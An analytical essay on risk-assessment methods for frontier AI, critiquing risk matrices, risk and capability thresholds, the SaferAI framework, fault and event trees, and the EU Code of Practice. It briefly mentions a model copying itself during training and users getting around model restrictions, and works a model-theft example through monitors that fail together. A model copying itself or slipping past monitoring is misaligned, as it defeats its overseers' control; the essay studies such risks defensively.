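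Koessler and Schuett do not cite the best-known criticism of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also rate the same risk differently because the categories are open to interpretation.

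A manager can move a risk out of the top likelihood band just by describing it in more detail. Suppose the top band starts at 10%, and a company puts the chance of a certain catastrophe at 12%. An analyst then divides the catastrophe into twelve separate routes, no two of which can happen together, each with a 1% chance. The total is still 12%, but all twelve entries now fall in a lower band.

In the second example, two risks fall in the same consequence band, which covers 50 to 100 deaths. The top likelihood band again starts at 10%.

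| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 50 | 5.5 | Top |
| B | 9% | 100 | 9 | Second |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B has more expected deaths. This happens because a small difference in likelihood puts them in different likelihood bands, while a twofold difference in deaths leaves them in the same severity band.

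Cox's most serious objection is that when more severe events are rarer, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than chance. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.4 is low on both scales, so it gets a low rating, and its likelihood times severity is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is high on one scale, so it gets a medium rating, but its product is only 0.065. This matters for AI companies because Koessler and Schuett want them to put rare catastrophes in the same matrix as more ordinary risks.

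It is less clear how often the problem occurs in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's objection on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more severe infections were indeed rarer. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Yet no real infection rated low posed a greater risk than one rated medium, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to produce that error. They recommend that people keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

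Others would replace the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes work on a quantitative tool based on attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The tool is attractive where good numbers exist. Without them, it would need the same uncertain guesses as the matrix, though at least these would not be obscured by grouping them into bands.

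### Whether the proposed remedies work

Koessler and Schuett recognise some of these weaknesses. They advise companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail, which would largely prevent the trick with the twelve routes. This advice would not help with risks A and B, where the bands cause the error.

They also suggest giving consequence more weight than likelihood. A risk with the worst possible consequence and a medium likelihood could then outrank a very likely risk with a medium consequence. This weighting makes sense for catastrophes, but it also leaves A above B, because both are in the same consequence band. To change that, the company would need narrower bands or the original figures.

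When likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett propose rating vulnerability instead. Analysts would use bow ties and STPA to judge how well existing controls work, and might also consider how quickly the harm would develop. This replaces a guess about an unprecedented event with questions that a company can investigate. But a vulnerability rating does not measure how often people will try to exploit a weakness, and a high, medium and low scale has the same problem at its boundaries.

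The top grade is therefore too generous if a company uses the matrix to rank its risks, but easier to defend if the matrix only displays the results of a fuller analysis. A company should keep the underlying estimates next to each rating and recheck any risk close to a boundary. If it has usable figures for both likelihood and harm, it should use them to compare risks directly.

### When to assess risks and what to do with the results

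Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, and again before particular decisions. In 2023, AI companies concentrated on the period before deployment. Koessler and Schuett recommend that they begin before training and repeat the assessment before smaller training runs, the final large run, fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and tests for dangerous capabilities. A model could cause harm before any customer uses it, for example by copying itself during training. Assessing risks at the planning stage also lets the company change the training method or add safeguards.

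No event automatically requires a particular technique. Koessler and Schuett recommend combining several, especially where uncertainty is high, and weighing the resources each requires against the value of what it might reveal. Before training a model, a company might use a typology to list possible dangers, a fishbone diagram to find their causes, a Delphi panel to estimate their likelihood and a matrix to present the results. These steps do not confirm one another, so if the panel's estimate is wrong, the matrix will repeat the mistake and make it look more certain.

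Koessler and Schuett also warn that assessing risks may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results. They tell companies to set up structures so that the results affect decisions, but do not say what these structures should look like. Before a Delphi exercise, a company could at least write down which result would delay a launch and who has authority to order the delay. If it waits until the results are in, commercial pressure will make it tempting to explain them away.

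To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a company needs a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it must not exceed. Koessler and Schuett assume that the company has one and leave open how to set it. They note that a company needs a tolerance to evaluate its risks, but should also use what it learns from assessing them to set that tolerance. Without one, a company can use a risk matrix to rank its risks, but not to judge whether any of them is acceptable.

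## What later frontier AI frameworks adopted, changed and added

Later works on managing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, use many of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommended. These works may not have taken the techniques from the review, since nine of the ten were already in the IEC standard. The sources a work cites when it introduces a technique are better evidence. Based on those citations, the review's influence is easy to show in one catalogue for people who draft AI standards, but harder to show elsewhere.

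### Who cites the review, and for what

The catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) has entries for eight of the review's ten techniques, including causal mapping and the Delphi technique, and each entry cites the review. It has no entries for the other two, which are typologies and taxonomies, and checklists, but it proposes its own taxonomy, and people can use its list of risk sources as a checklist.

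Gipiškis and colleagues placed their catalogue's entries in the public domain so that anyone drafting a standard or code of practice could copy them, with or without attribution. This makes the review's influence hard to trace. A technique in a standard could have come from the review through the catalogue without a citation, or the drafters could equally have taken it from IEC.

The catalogue describes each technique but doesn't say when to use it, and it leaves out the review's grades. Its example scales for a risk matrix also suit much smaller harms than those the review was about. The top severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the bottom likelihood level covers everything under 1%. The matrix would therefore give the same severity score to an accident that killed one person and a catastrophe that killed a million, and the same likelihood score to a 0.9% chance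 and a one-in-a-million chance. A company that copied these scales could not use the matrix to compare the review's main risks.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys unresolved problems at each stage of risk management. It cites the review on the fishbone method and taxonomies. It repeats the review's advice to use the fishbone method where risk sources are uncertain, and its warning that the method handles interactions, such as competition between companies, poorly. It also repeats the review's case for taxonomies and its caution that a taxonomy can look complete when there are no data to check it against. It cites IEC instead for scenario analysis, bow ties and risk matrices.

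The review has a weaker link to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation SaferAI. The framework mentions the review as earlier work on techniques for AI developers, but cites a 2018 paper by Coccia for fishbone diagrams and a 2007 article by Hsu and Sandford for the Delphi technique. Nothing shows that Campos and colleagues chose either technique because of the review.

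### Deciding how much risk is too much

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, took up a question that the review had left open: how to set a risk tolerance. They distinguish a limit on risk itself from two substitutes that are easier to measure:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computing power used in training. Companies can measure it early and easily, but it is a very rough guide to risk, so it should only pick out models that need a closer look.
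- A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. It is a better guide, and companies can test for it.
- A **risk threshold** limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might rule out any model that raises the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

Other industries have numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

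Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to call the risk acceptable after seeing the results, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do so.

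This is a sensible compromise, but the uncertainty remains. A company that cannot estimate the risk from a model also cannot say with much confidence which capability would push that risk over the limit. The compromise still helps because the company has to give a reason for its capability threshold, and outsiders can challenge that reason.

### How the SaferAI framework turns a limit into rules

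Campos and colleagues describe in more detail how to get from a limit on risk to a decision about a model. A company first sets its risk tolerance, ideally as the probability of a given amount of harm over a period of time. If the harm is hard to quantify, the company can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

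The company then chooses measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the situation is, usually a model's score on a capability test. It can also come from outside the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the level of security against model theft or the number of times per month that users get around the model's restrictions.

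Each indicator has a threshold, and the company pairs the thresholds in if-then rules. In a fictional example from the framework, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If a company cannot meet the required control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

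To find the right thresholds, the company needs a risk model, which sets out step by step how a capability could lead to harm and how likely each step is. A Delphi panel of experts could help by judging, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. The company would learn something about real-world harm from a test built from such tasks, but not from an ordinary benchmark score.

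Once a company has fixed two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold), the third follows. Suppose the tolerance for some harm is 1% a year, and a model with a certain test score would have a 5% chance a year of causing that harm without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least 80% of the risk. If a later model raised the chance without safeguards to 20%, they would have to remove 95%. If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, the company must not build a model that raises that chance above 10%. Campos and colleagues think the available safeguards usually limit companies in this way, because few exist against the worst risks.

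The weak point is the estimate that links a test score to a harm. If experts put the risk at 5%, safeguards that remove 80% of it would meet a 1% tolerance. But if the true risk is 15%, the same safeguards leave 3%, and the indicators would not reveal the error. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They also expect capability tests to become insufficient once models are clearly able to cause serious harm. Companies would then need positive evidence that a model will not cause such harm, and in early 2025 no method could provide strong evidence of this for language models.

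The framework also covers matters that the review left out or left vague. It includes open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. They might find that a model can help with dangerous biology by reading long documents that a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Koessler and Schuett had told companies to make sure that assessments affect decisions, but had not explained how. Campos and colleagues propose a senior manager responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer who challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions, oversight by the board, and independent auditors.

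### The return of fault trees and event trees

For risk modelling, Campos and colleagues look to nuclear power and aviation, where analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees and event trees with probabilities and severities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* dates the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of reactor safety in the United States.

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance each year that an attacker steals an employee's login and tries to copy a company's model. An automatic monitor and a human reviewer both check large file transfers, and each misses 10% of attempts. An event tree starts with the stolen login and follows each branch to an outcome.

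| Outcome in a given year | If the two safeguards fail independently | If the reviewer fails half the time once the monitor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| No stolen login | 80% | 80% |
| Monitor catches the attempt | 18% | 18% |
| Monitor fails, reviewer catches it | 1.8% | 1% |
| Both fail and the attacker gets the model | 0.2% | 1% |

The risk of theft is five times as high in the last column, but testing each safeguard separately might not reveal this. The reviewer could miss about 5.6% of the attempts that the monitor catches and half of those that it doesn't, and still miss 10% overall. With a risk tolerance of 0.5% a year, the company would accept the lower risk but reject the higher one.

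A fault tree starts with the theft and works backward to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. One route to the theft is a stolen login, a failed monitor and a failed reviewer together. If the monitor and the reviewer rely on the same log, like the controls in the rate-limit example, a stolen login and a broken log are enough. Analysts use these smallest sufficient combinations, called minimal cut sets, to find weak points.

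Barrett and Baum proposed both kinds of tree in their 2017 chapter on catastrophic AI risk. Koessler and Schuett objected that the trees reduce a risk to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains, while a real AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another. But they were objecting to the trees on their own and thought variations could be very useful, so the later revival of the trees contradicts their review less than it appears to.

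*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes such variations, which combine the trees with structured expert estimates, simulations, and methods that represent how one event changes the probability of another. This would deal with the problem in the table if someone can estimate how often the reviewer fails after the monitor has failed. Without a record of past failures, that estimate is another expert guess.

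Explicit dependencies only partly answer the objection. In one of the paper's examples, an event tree branches on whether criminals adapt a phishing model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether it compromises critical infrastructure. Each answer is still yes or no, although defenders might detect a real attack late or only in part. The paper also points out that a phishing attacker's 101st attempt benefits from the failure of the first 100. A tree that gave every attempt the same chance of success would underestimate the risk of an eventual breach.

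In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) move further from the classical method. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never imagined. They therefore trace paths between a system's capabilities and harms in society, working from both ends, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact figures. They give up some detail on each path to cover more of them.

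Broad bands reflect uncertainty better when there are few data, but they can be too broad for a decision. A band from 0.1% to 1% would contain both results in the table, so a company would not know whether it had exceeded a tolerance of 0.5%.

The 2026 workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* restates the limits of existing methods. Classical methods rely on analysts being able to specify most failures in advance, and current risk models cannot handle the number of variables and interactions in AI. Bayesian networks represent dependencies well, but they become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them. Because Wisakanto and several people from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, its admissions about these methods are more convincing, but its description of Wisakanto's framework as robust deserves less weight.

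For now, the trees seem most useful for narrow scenarios with identifiable steps, such as model theft. The 2023 objection to them still holds for competition between companies or a gradual loss of control. Their revival also isn't evidence of the review's influence, since this work draws mainly on nuclear power and aerospace.

### What the EU asks for and what companies do

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to model systemic risks and estimate how large they are. The code calls for state-of-the-art methods but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, does not define them. There is no consensus on which methods qualify, so companies largely choose their own.

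According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code also lets companies express likelihood and harm as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. A company could rate a risk as "moderate", or give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. A rating of "moderate" would make it very hard to tell whether the risk is above a numerical tolerance. The Code's acceptance of matrices matches the review's advice, but this isn't evidence that the review influenced the Code, because matrices were common long before 2023.

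The Code is stricter about safety margins. Companies have to allow for errors in the assessment, improvements in the model after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 1% and an unprotected risk of 5%, safeguards that removed 80% of the risk would leave no margin. A company aiming for 0.5% would need safeguards that removed 90%.

Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' published frameworks often lack such margins. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, but companies use these differently. Meta largely uses its thresholds to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs to decide when particular safety and security standards apply. The frameworks also tend to assess each risk separately, without setting an acceptable level of total risk.

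When Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of risk tolerance they recommend. Companies had therefore adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues advised, which are easier to measure, but not the risk thresholds meant to justify them. This did not break the promises that 16 companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk but were allowed to define them in terms of capabilities.

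Many companies also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, which a fixed risk tolerance would prevent. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten models can reach about 2.6 times the original level, although no single increase looked large.

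A company's risk may also be low only because its models cannot yet do much harm. In the SaferAI framework's terms, the risk indicators would then look reassuring even if the control indicators did not, but the risk could rise with the next, more capable model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for frontier AI are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions, so companies cannot be very sure how well they would work.
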